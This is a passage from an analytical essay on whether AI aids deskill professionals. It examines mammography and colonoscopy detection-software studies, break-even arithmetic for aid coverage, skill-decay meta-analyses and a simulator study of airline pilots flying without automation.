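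Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which also reports a shortage of breast radiologists.

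Gommers and colleagues also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear scan, and found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to make an increase of more than about 18% in the AI group unlikely.

These are large gains, and anyone who worries about deskilling has to explain why a hospital should give them up. But the trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, when most of its radiologists had presumably learned to read scans without AI. We do not know whether radiologists who learn to read scans with AI will do as well in the same procedure.

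### Skills that people have already given up

The surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, which is done through small cuts, would fix complications when they did not know how to open the abdomen. 15 to 20 years later, "they don't need to open the belly", he says in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026). The technology has improved enough that surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

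Appiah gives older examples of individuals losing a skill while overall performance improved. Sailors stopped reading the sky closely when they got sextants, and satellite navigation later replaced the sextant. Owners of early cars had to be part-time mechanics, while few drivers today could repair an engine. Students may not even have lost much skill by using calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which students who used them got better at calculation and problem-solving.

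The precedents are encouraging, but they come from people looking back at technologies that succeeded. Chehade offers no figures on the complications that still require open surgery, or on patients who were harmed while the technology was still improving. During those years, hospitals presumably still employed older surgeons who could open an abdomen. A chat assistant can also take over the decision about what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the student.

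### When the aid makes up for the lost skill

Suppose that an operator's unaided detection falls from u₀ to u₁, aided detection is a, and the aid is available for a share q of cases. The crew does better than the operator used to do alone if

q·a + (1 − q)·u₁ > u₀, which means q > (u₀ − u₁) / (a − u₁), provided that a is larger than u₁.

In the Polish study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced the software to 22.4% afterwards.

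The aided rate is harder to choose. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points on average. Adding this to the old unaided rate gives 36.5%, and the clinics' overall ADR then exceeds its old level once the aid covers 43% of cases. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in those trials had already got worse at working without AI, which would make the aid look better than it is. In that case we should add the 8.1 points to the new, lower rate, and the aid would have to cover 74% of cases.

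A newer meta-analysis of 48 trials, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, estimates that the software used in the Polish clinics multiplies the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 1.26. The answer again depends on which unaided rate we start from.

| Assumed aided rate | Where it comes from | Share of cases the aid must cover |
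|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | Old unaided rate plus 8.1 points | More than 43% |
| 35.8% | Old unaided rate times 1.26 | More than 45% |
| 30.5% | New unaided rate plus 8.1 points | More than 74% |
| 28.2% | New unaided rate times 1.26 | No share is enough |
| 25.3% | Observed in the Polish clinics | No share is enough |

The last row shows the rate the Polish doctors actually achieved with the software on, when they found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). At that rate, they would have found adenomas in fewer patients than before even if they had used the software for everyone. The drop from the old 28.4% may be due to chance once we allow for differences between the patients, so it does not prove that the clinics ended up worse off. But there is no sign of the gain expected from the trials. *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* (Hassan, Maselli and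 Repici, 2024) also found no improvement in a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies of everyday practice, although it rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

These calculations are all illustrative. They assume the AI caused the whole fall in unaided detection, which other researchers dispute, and they apply averages from trials elsewhere to four Polish clinics. Still, they show that Appiah's argument about colonoscopy depends less on how much skill doctors lose than on whether the gains in trials carry over to ordinary clinics.

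The same figures can be used to estimate how preserving a skill affects overall detection. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. Take the most favourable aided rate, 36.5%, and suppose that the software is down for 5% of cases. The doctors' 6-point loss of unaided skill then lowers overall detection by 0.3 points (5% of 6). If the clinic switches the software off for another 10% of patients, and this practice fully restores the old unaided rate, it regains the 0.3 points. But it loses 0.8 points (10% of 8.1) because the old unaided rate is 8.1 points below the aided rate. Practice on this scale would raise overall detection only if the software were down for more than 13.5% of cases.

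This is a strong argument against practising on patients, but a much weaker one against practising on recorded examinations or in a simulator. That kind of practice takes up the doctor's time, but a hospital that has just cut its reading workload by 44% could use some of the time saved.

### Where averages mislead

If the aid tends to fail on difficult cases, the operator needs more skill than the break-even calculation suggests. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a program on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1%. But it gave that score to 44.5% of the cancers found between screenings, practically the same as the older version's 45.0%. The update improved the program mainly on cancers that radiologists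 were already finding.

The sum also spreads failures evenly over time. If an aid is unavailable for 1% of the year, that could mean about 14 minutes a day, or more than three days in a row at every hospital that runs the same software. During a short outage, a doctor can wait or ask a colleague elsewhere. When Zurich lost its conflict alert in 2002, the one in Karlsruhe still worked. A fault in software that both centres shared could have disabled both alerts.

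An organisation may also not know how often its aid is working. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A hospital in that position would greatly overestimate q, putting it close to 100% in the calculation.

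The most serious difficulty is that the aided rate may depend on unaided skill. Appiah concedes that collaboration requires competence. He describes an experiment in which people were better than a program at sorting pictures of similar birds, and the two together did better than either alone. People were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, and on that task they overruled the program too often and made the result worse. If the operators' judgement declines over the years, the crew could move from the first situation towards the second, and a would fall along with u₁.

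How far this happens probably depends on how easy the advice is to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the spot, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that would have produced it. In one trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests the difficulty of checking a diagnosis as one explanation for these results. Findings that the AI misses are also hard to catch. In a small experiment that Sánchez reviews, radiology readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had overlooked when they had its help than when they worked without it.

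The 92% figure is a problem for anyone who uses the joint-result view to defend the human role. If only results count, the best crew for some tasks may have no human in it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* accepts part of this conclusion and argues for redesigning the human role around specifying tasks, checking output and overseeing the machine.

### Back-up machines and back-up people

Supporters of the joint-result view can reply that not every operator needs to be able to take over when the machine fails. A hospital could keep a second program for the days when the first is down. That program might do well, since AI alone found about 98% as many breast cancers as two radiologists did in a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But a second program protects against an outage only if it does not share the first one's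 servers or supplier. It may also miss the same tumours. According to the Norwegian study, several mammography programs have almost identical accuracy and may have reached a ceiling, although programs with equal accuracy need not make the same mistakes.

Another reply is to keep the old skill in a few specialists. Appiah's example is the US Naval Academy, which revived lessons in navigating by the stars because of worries about GPS jamming. He argues that most sailors will never need a sextant, but a few who can use one may be enough to guide a fleet.

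The details of this case are less reassuring. The U.S. Navy says its officer-training programme at universities stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000, and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. In 2011 the Navy restored the training for navigators and assistant navigators on surface warships, according to the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator. This is the specialist solution that Appiah has in mind. But the Academy's revived course is a three-hour introduction, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The article adds that Coast Guard policy requires crews of the largest ships to stay proficient, yet most sextants get more attention during the annual inventory than from officers on watch.

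A specialist can also leave, as the Finnish accountants found when they lost the one colleague who had kept up with the rules.

The remaining reply is that aids will become so reliable that the lost skill hardly matters, as happened with many surgical complications. The arithmetic supports this, since if the aid is missing in one case in a thousand, a six-point loss of unaided skill lowers overall detection by 0.006 points. But the argument works only if a rare failure does no more harm than an ordinary miss. One missed adenoma in a thousand patients adds little to the many that doctors already miss, whereas a controller who fails once in a thousand conflicts may lose two aircraft.

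### Choosing which skills to keep

In Tanner's article, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asks, "What are the skills that we need to retain?" An organisation can make the question manageable by asking it about each step of a job.

The importance of unaided skill depends heavily on whether the task can wait. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies until its software is running again, but an air traffic controller has a minute or two to separate aircraft. Every controller on shift therefore needs the unaided skill, while the clinic has less reason to prepare for outages. Its doctors still need to be good at searching for growths, because they have to catch what the software misses while it is on.

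If a task can wait and people can check the aid without the old skill, the organisation can consider how hard the skill would be to recover. The Finnish accountants needed many months to recover theirs. Keeping a written method and having two people work a few examples by hand each year would have taken less effort. Letting the last expert retire would be much riskier if nobody outside the organisation could teach the skill.

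Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that people who practise a mental task get better at it but show little broader improvement. This suggests that a doctor who gives up one narrow skill need not get worse at others. It also means that practising a related skill is a poor substitute for practising the one the organisation wants to keep.

Some skills may be worth keeping whatever their effect on the joint result. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) argues that people should not hand over the skills their autonomy depends on, such as making informed decisions about their own lives, taking part in democratic decisions and making moral judgements. One of its arguments uses the hypothetical case of an electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronic devices. Appiah similarly separates back-up skills, which a few people can hold for everyone, from judgement, imagination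 and empathy, which he thinks people need to exercise every day.

Under these criteria, an endoscopist could give up a good deal of technical skill, but she could not let a program decide whether a frail 85-year-old patient should have the examination, because that decision depends on what the patient values as well as on the chance of finding a growth.

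## Do experienced doctors get worse when the aid is switched off? The colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying deskilling among experts. Many clinics already record how often each doctor finds a growth, a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed, and patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Researchers in three countries have used such records to follow endoscopists who worked with AI. Detection rates without AI fell in Poland, held steady in Japan, and did not clearly rise or fall in Norway.

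### How the software advises

An endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and does most of the searching while slowly pulling it back. The software analyses the live video and draws a box on the monitor around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. Some systems also make a sound. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it.

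The software can only mark what the camera sees. The doctor still has to clean the lining, look behind its folds and take enough time. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) point out that current systems do not warn a doctor who has left part of the lining unseen or is withdrawing the camera too fast. The software therefore takes over part of the visual search, while the doctor still handles the instrument. If advice erodes skill, doctors would be expected to get worse at visual search rather than at handling the instrument.

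An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues suggests how that could happen. With the software on, doctors moved their eyes less across the screen and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors wait for the software to draw a box instead of searching systematically. But the experiment measured doctors while they had the software, so it doesn't show whether the habit persists when the software is off.

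### Four Polish clinics, before and after

Budzyń and colleagues studied four clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late November and December 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done on days when it was off in roughly the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

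The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) in the two periods, with 1 meaning no change. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, they found a ratio of 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

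The claim about deskilling rests on comparing autumn 2021 with the following winter. That comparison was not randomised, although the clinics belonged to a randomised trial called ACCEPT. The trial randomly assigned which days had the software once the clinics owned it, which allows a fair comparison of "on" days with "off" days. To test deskilling in the same way, researchers would have had to give the software to some clinics at random and withhold it from others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether the trial's random assignment covered all the unaided patients in the second period.

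Secondary accounts get other details wrong. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that detection fell especially among less experienced endoscopists, but the study included no beginners. Detection fell most at the clinics with the highest starting rates.

### Was the software responsible?

The patients differed between the two periods. The later group had more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), and doctors find more adenomas in men, so Budzyń and colleagues argue that detection should have gone up. But the later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and age matters more than sex. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, and they did not know why 37% of patients had come for the examination. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups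 probably remain after the adjustment.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which is one likely source of such differences. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have been at lower risk in ways nobody recorded.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), raises workload as an objection, noting that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that tired or hurried doctors may miss more. However, these figures count only diagnostic examinations. Some of the increase presumably replaced the suspended screening work, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

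Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues defend the short period by arguing that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much for other reasons over a few months. This argument weakens some rival explanations, but it also makes Osmani's suggestion more plausible, because such a stable skill is presumably hard to lose in three months. Sánchez adds that the season could explain part of the decline.

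Other measures in the study did not fall significantly. The doctors found 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.43 afterwards (p = 0.071). They found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at nearly the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says this pattern is hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss.

That is too strong for the total number of adenomas, which fell by about 20%, close to the 21% fall in the ADR. Patients with at least one adenoma had 1.9 on average in both periods, so the two measures reflect the same decline. The total varies more from patient to patient, so its decline is harder to distinguish from chance. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is better evidence against a serious loss, but it rests on roughly 49 such adenomas before and 41 afterwards, too few to rule out a fall of almost half.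 If the rate really was steady, the doctors were missing small adenomas and still finding the most dangerous ones.

The fall also varied between clinics. Detection dropped by 12.1 percentage points at the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and by 8.4 points at the next highest. At the other two it dropped by about 4 points and by less than 1. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large drops, because a rate that is high partly through luck tends to come down. Regression would explain the differences between clinics better than the overall fall. If luck were the only cause, we would expect some clinics to have started with unluckily low rates and improved, but none did.

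The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's drop may be due to chance. With so few doctors, the difference between the two groups may have more to do with where they worked than with their sex.

The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. If the doctors hurried on days without the software, they could fix the problem by slowing down and would not need retraining.

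In a letter about the study that the journal published in December 2025, Van de Sande and colleagues proposed that doctors had reallocated their skill. When software reliably detects polyps, doctors may watch for them less closely and pay more attention to exposing the whole lining or deciding what a growth is. Their unaided ADR could then fall while other parts of their work improved. The Polish data show no such improvement, but the researchers did not measure how thoroughly doctors exposed the lining.

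In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the decline might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, growths that take more mental effort to spot and were not counted in the Polish ADR.

### Three years in Yokohama

A hospital in Yokohama put polyp-detection software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors regularly worked both with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed these doctors from January 2021 to December 2023. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 examined without it, so that the groups were similar in age, sex,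 reason for the examination and bowel cleanliness. They did not randomise patients.

They also divided the doctors by their ADR before the software arrived. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved in their unaided procedures and kept up the higher rate. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change. Regression to the mean cannot explain the first group's result, because it would have pulled their rates down. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference report on the same study, gives an overall ADR of 40.5% with the software and 32.4% without it.

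This study is the most direct challenge to the Polish result, because doctors in both places alternated between aided and unaided work. Three years is also long enough for a slow decline to appear. But every doctor in the study had access to the software, so nobody knows how their unaided detection would have changed without it. Improvement through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

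The method may also have missed a quick early drop. Okumura and colleagues tracked each group with a running chart that compares results with set limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance, so doctors who fell from 40% to 34% in the first weeks might still have met the standard.

The editorial on the study calls its result reassuring but notes that the data came from one hospital, the research team included developers of the software, and no beginners took part.

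Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors had found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without the software and 16 in the group examined with it. Henry and East suggested that the boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, a doctor could keep up her ADR while getting worse at finding serious growths.

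They also reported that doctors detected high-grade adenomas, which contain more abnormal cells, significantly more often without the software. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the rates as 4.6% without it and 3.0% with it, but the counts it gives, 79 and 72, are nearly equal in two groups of 2,356 patients. The percentages fit the counts only if they are shares of all the growths found. Doctors found more growths with the software, so high-grade adenomas made up a smaller share even though their number hardly changed.

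The difference in cancers remains when we count patients, but 47 cancers are weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.001 implies. The Yokohama researchers point out that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors would hardly have needed the aid to see them. They suspect the two groups of patients differed in a way the matching missed.

### Norway, where the doctors gave the software back

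Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had doctors stop using the software altogether. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

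The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, the measure Norway's quality registry uses. This measure does not require a laboratory result, but doctors have to estimate the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument, and they may count polyps that are not adenomas.

Experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they gave it up. The odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Pedersen and colleagues report this as no significant change, but it is compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, since an odds ratio of 0.76 would take the rate from 28.3% to 23.1%. It is also compatible with a rise of about two points.

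This estimate does not adjust for the type of patient. The share of the experienced doctors' patients who came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer went from 11.4% in the first phase to 8.0% in the last. These doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so the change in patients may account for part of the small fall.

A more serious limitation is that the experienced doctors did not find more polyps while the software was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it and did not use it effectively. Some found the sound especially disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the boxes have little chance to become dependent on them, so the study is weaker evidence about doctors who rely on the software. A German trial among experienced doctors in private practice also found no significant gain, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection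 Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026).

### The Norwegian trainees

The less experienced doctors did benefit while they had the software, as their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84). After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3%, which looks like a lasting gain of more than four points.

Almost all of that apparent gain comes from a change in who did the procedures. Three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. If each doctor had repeated their first-phase rate, the group would still have reached 35.8%. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.34. That range covers anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of nearly seven.

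The trainees' unchanged score is hard to interpret, because they might have been expected to improve with practice in the average of 17 months between their first and last phases. If similar doctors without the software would have improved in that time, these trainees missed some learning, which would be a case of never-skilling. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Schult and colleagues in which trainees' detection stopped improving after 300 colonoscopies, so some of the seven may already have levelled off.

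Researchers could settle this by following trainees who never had the software and comparing them with trainees who did. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and reported better quality measures among those who had trained with the software, but their study included only six endoscopists.

Pedersen and colleagues also looked at each doctor separately. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse between the first phase and the last and three got better. Among the trainees, three got worse, two got better and two stayed the same. The researchers interpret this as no overall effect in either direction. But with around 100 procedures per phase, chance alone can move a doctor's rate by more than ten points, so these results are weak evidence about any individual doctor. One experienced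 doctor's rate almost doubled, from 14.3% to 27.7%, but the last-phase figure was based on only 47 colonoscopies.

### Why the results might differ

| | Poland | Yokohama | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Exposure to the software | About three months | Up to three years | One phase, usually 70 to 300 procedures per doctor |
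| Doctors | 19, all with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Software during unaided work | Off that day | Not in that room | Removed |
| Doctors who never had it | None | None | None |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6.0 points | Held, and rose among high detectors | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues found no decline, and they suggest this may be because deskilling is temporary and fades once the software is removed. The Polish doctors did their unaided procedures in the same weeks as their aided ones, when any effect of the software should have been strongest. The Norwegian doctors had time to readjust. Among the experienced ones, the last phase came about four months after the middle one on average, so a few bad weeks would hardly have affected the result.

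A drop that fades so quickly would look more like lapsed attention or dependence on cues than lost skill. A doctor who will soon have the boxes again has little reason to change how she searches on a day without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. The Yokohama doctors count against it, because they too moved between aided and unaided work and showed no decline. The explanation could still hold if their detection dropped soon after the software arrived and the chart did not show it.

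The results may also differ partly because the researchers counted adenomas of different sizes. If the Polish doctors mainly missed adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the same decline would not have shown up in the Norwegian figures. This would also fit the steady rate of advanced adenomas in Poland. But Okumura and colleagues counted adenomas of every size, so the difference in counting cannot explain why detection held up in Yokohama.

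The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. Their intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89, which at a starting rate of 28% means a fall of roughly two to five percentage points. The overlap is only a rough guide because the outcomes differ, but the data are consistent with a modest decline in both countries. They are also consistent with no decline in Norway and a fall in Poland caused by a change in patients. A lasting loss of much more than five points looks unlikely among experienced doctors, at least among those who used the software as little as the Norwegians seem to have done.

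Yuichi Mori is an author of the Polish paper, the Norwegian paper and the conference report from Yokohama, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The Polish paper discloses that he has received consultancy and speaker's fees from Olympus, which makes the software used in that study.

Reviewers' conclusions depend on which studies they include. Lenharo writes that AI is starting to cause deskilling in medicine. Sánchez found direct evidence only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* sets the Polish study beside the Norwegian one and calls the evidence inconsistent, which is the more accurate description.

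The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports that Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a commentary on the Polish study, called for crossover studies, which compare the same doctors with and without the software. Usually, some doctors start with the software and others start without it. The Norwegian study comes close to this design, but all 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, so Pedersen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the software from the effect of time passing.

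### Clinics that never had the software

None of the three studies included doctors who went without the software throughout, but a much larger American study did. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 Veterans Health Administration facilities randomly selected to receive the software with 97 that did not get it. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

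This helps to test Budzyń and colleagues' suspicion that earlier trials made AI look better than it was because doctors in the comparison groups had been deskilled. Doctors at the 97 American facilities had presumably had little or no exposure to the software at work, so it is unlikely to have reduced their skill. The equipped facilities still improved by almost five points relative to those 97, so deskilling does not explain the benefit, at least in this health system.

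At the comparison facilities, which didn't have the software, detection drifted by less than a percentage point across some 227,000 colonoscopies. Detection at four small clinics could easily drift further in a few months, and the Polish researchers had no comparison group to measure that drift.

Dominitz and colleagues describe the risk of deskilling as undetermined. They knew which facilities had the devices but not which procedures doctors had used them for, so they could not identify the unaided ones. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports a survey of 124 of the endoscopists. About three-quarters said they used the software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. In the same article, Dominitz asked whether doctors who train with the devices will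 learn "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps". An editorial published with the study raised the concern that the software might act as a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until someone takes it away, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will soon have no clinics without them to use for comparison. It could still study deskilling by recording when doctors use the devices and asking some doctors to work without them for a time.

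## Which skills fade, and how fast: pilots and flight planners

The colonoscopy researchers measured how often doctors found a growth, which depends on how well they search, judge and handle the instrument. Aviation researchers have tested the parts of a pilot's job separately. In their experiments, pilots kept most of their skill at handling the controls but often lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. To judge how much of this comes from working with automation, we first need to know how quickly people lose a skill they stop using altogether.

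### Skills that people stop using

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after a period without practice. The paper expressed each loss as an effect size, the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). An effect size of −1 means that the average person's score after the gap would have ranked about 16th from the bottom out of 100 at the end of training.

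| Time without practice | Number of results | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

People are unlikely to regain a skill between the second week and the third month without practising it. The effect sizes rise and fall from row to row because each row pools different tasks, and some rows contain very few results. The table shows that people lose a lot of skill, but we can't use it to predict how much a particular person will have lost by a particular month. Also, about 88% of the results come from laboratories.

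*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplace training. Wang and colleagues published the analysis as a book chapter in 2013. The average loss was −0.38, smaller than the −0.95 that Arthur and colleagues found. For gaps of more than a day, the average loss ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, again with no clear trend over time.

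*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) combines 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, including enough studies with long gaps to estimate how fast skills fade. People who stopped using a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed. These figures cover only skills that involve movement, so they would apply to inserting a breathing tube but not to deciding which patient needs one. Tatel (2023) explains in the dissertation behind the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, that reciting the steps of a procedure did not count.

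At this estimated rate, people who stop practising completely lose a little under a quarter of their gains in accuracy in three months. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth in a similar time, although they still did some colonoscopies without the software. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but forgetting would have to be unusually fast to explain the Polish result. Lapsed attention or a change in patients seems more likely.

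Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75), and more accuracy (−1.00) than speed (−0.32). These comparisons combine gaps of all lengths, so part of the difference could come from researchers testing some kinds of task later than others. They also left out studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads during the gap. People who keep thinking a task through may lose less of it, which matters when a pilot watches a machine do the work.

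Earlier reviewers thought the best protection against forgetting was overlearning, or continuing to train after reaching the required standard. In one experiment, soldiers who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of the procedure. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit overall. Arthur and colleagues found little difference between degrees of overlearning, but only 30 of their 178 results included information about it, so their analysis is weak evidence against the idea. If overlearning protects a skill, we should expect doctors with 27 years of practice to forget more slowly than the students in most experiments.

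*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people retain. One difficulty is that people relearn during the test, a point Tatel and Ackerman also raise. If a researcher averages ten attempts, the later ones may hide a poor first attempt, and an operator whose aid has just failed may get only one.

### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

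Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped all their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots today seldom stop flying for that long, but much of their flying is automated. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots, with an average of about 17,800 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

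Some of the equipment acts for the pilot. The autopilot moves the controls, and the flight management computer follows the route. Other equipment only advises. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, which the pilot can then make by hand. An alerting system monitors the instruments, reports failures and recommends how to respond.

All 16 pilots had trained extensively without an autopilot or flight director. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and followed the flight director by hand to stay in practice, but only two ever switched off both.

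They still flew fairly well with both off. While approaching the airport area, they strayed from the course in 1 of 48 assignments, missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble during the busy moment of breaking off a landing and climbing away. According to the results table, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, although the article's text gives the worse result for flying with it.

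The pilots did worse at navigation, and only one made no navigation errors. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had once learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. But seven misjudged where to break off the landing, and six failed to fly the heading printed on the chart for a broken-off landing. Four read out an altitude from the chart but never descended to it. Altitude errors in this part of the test averaged 4,686 feet, compared with about 730 feet when the pilots were flying by hand along a route the computer was tracking.

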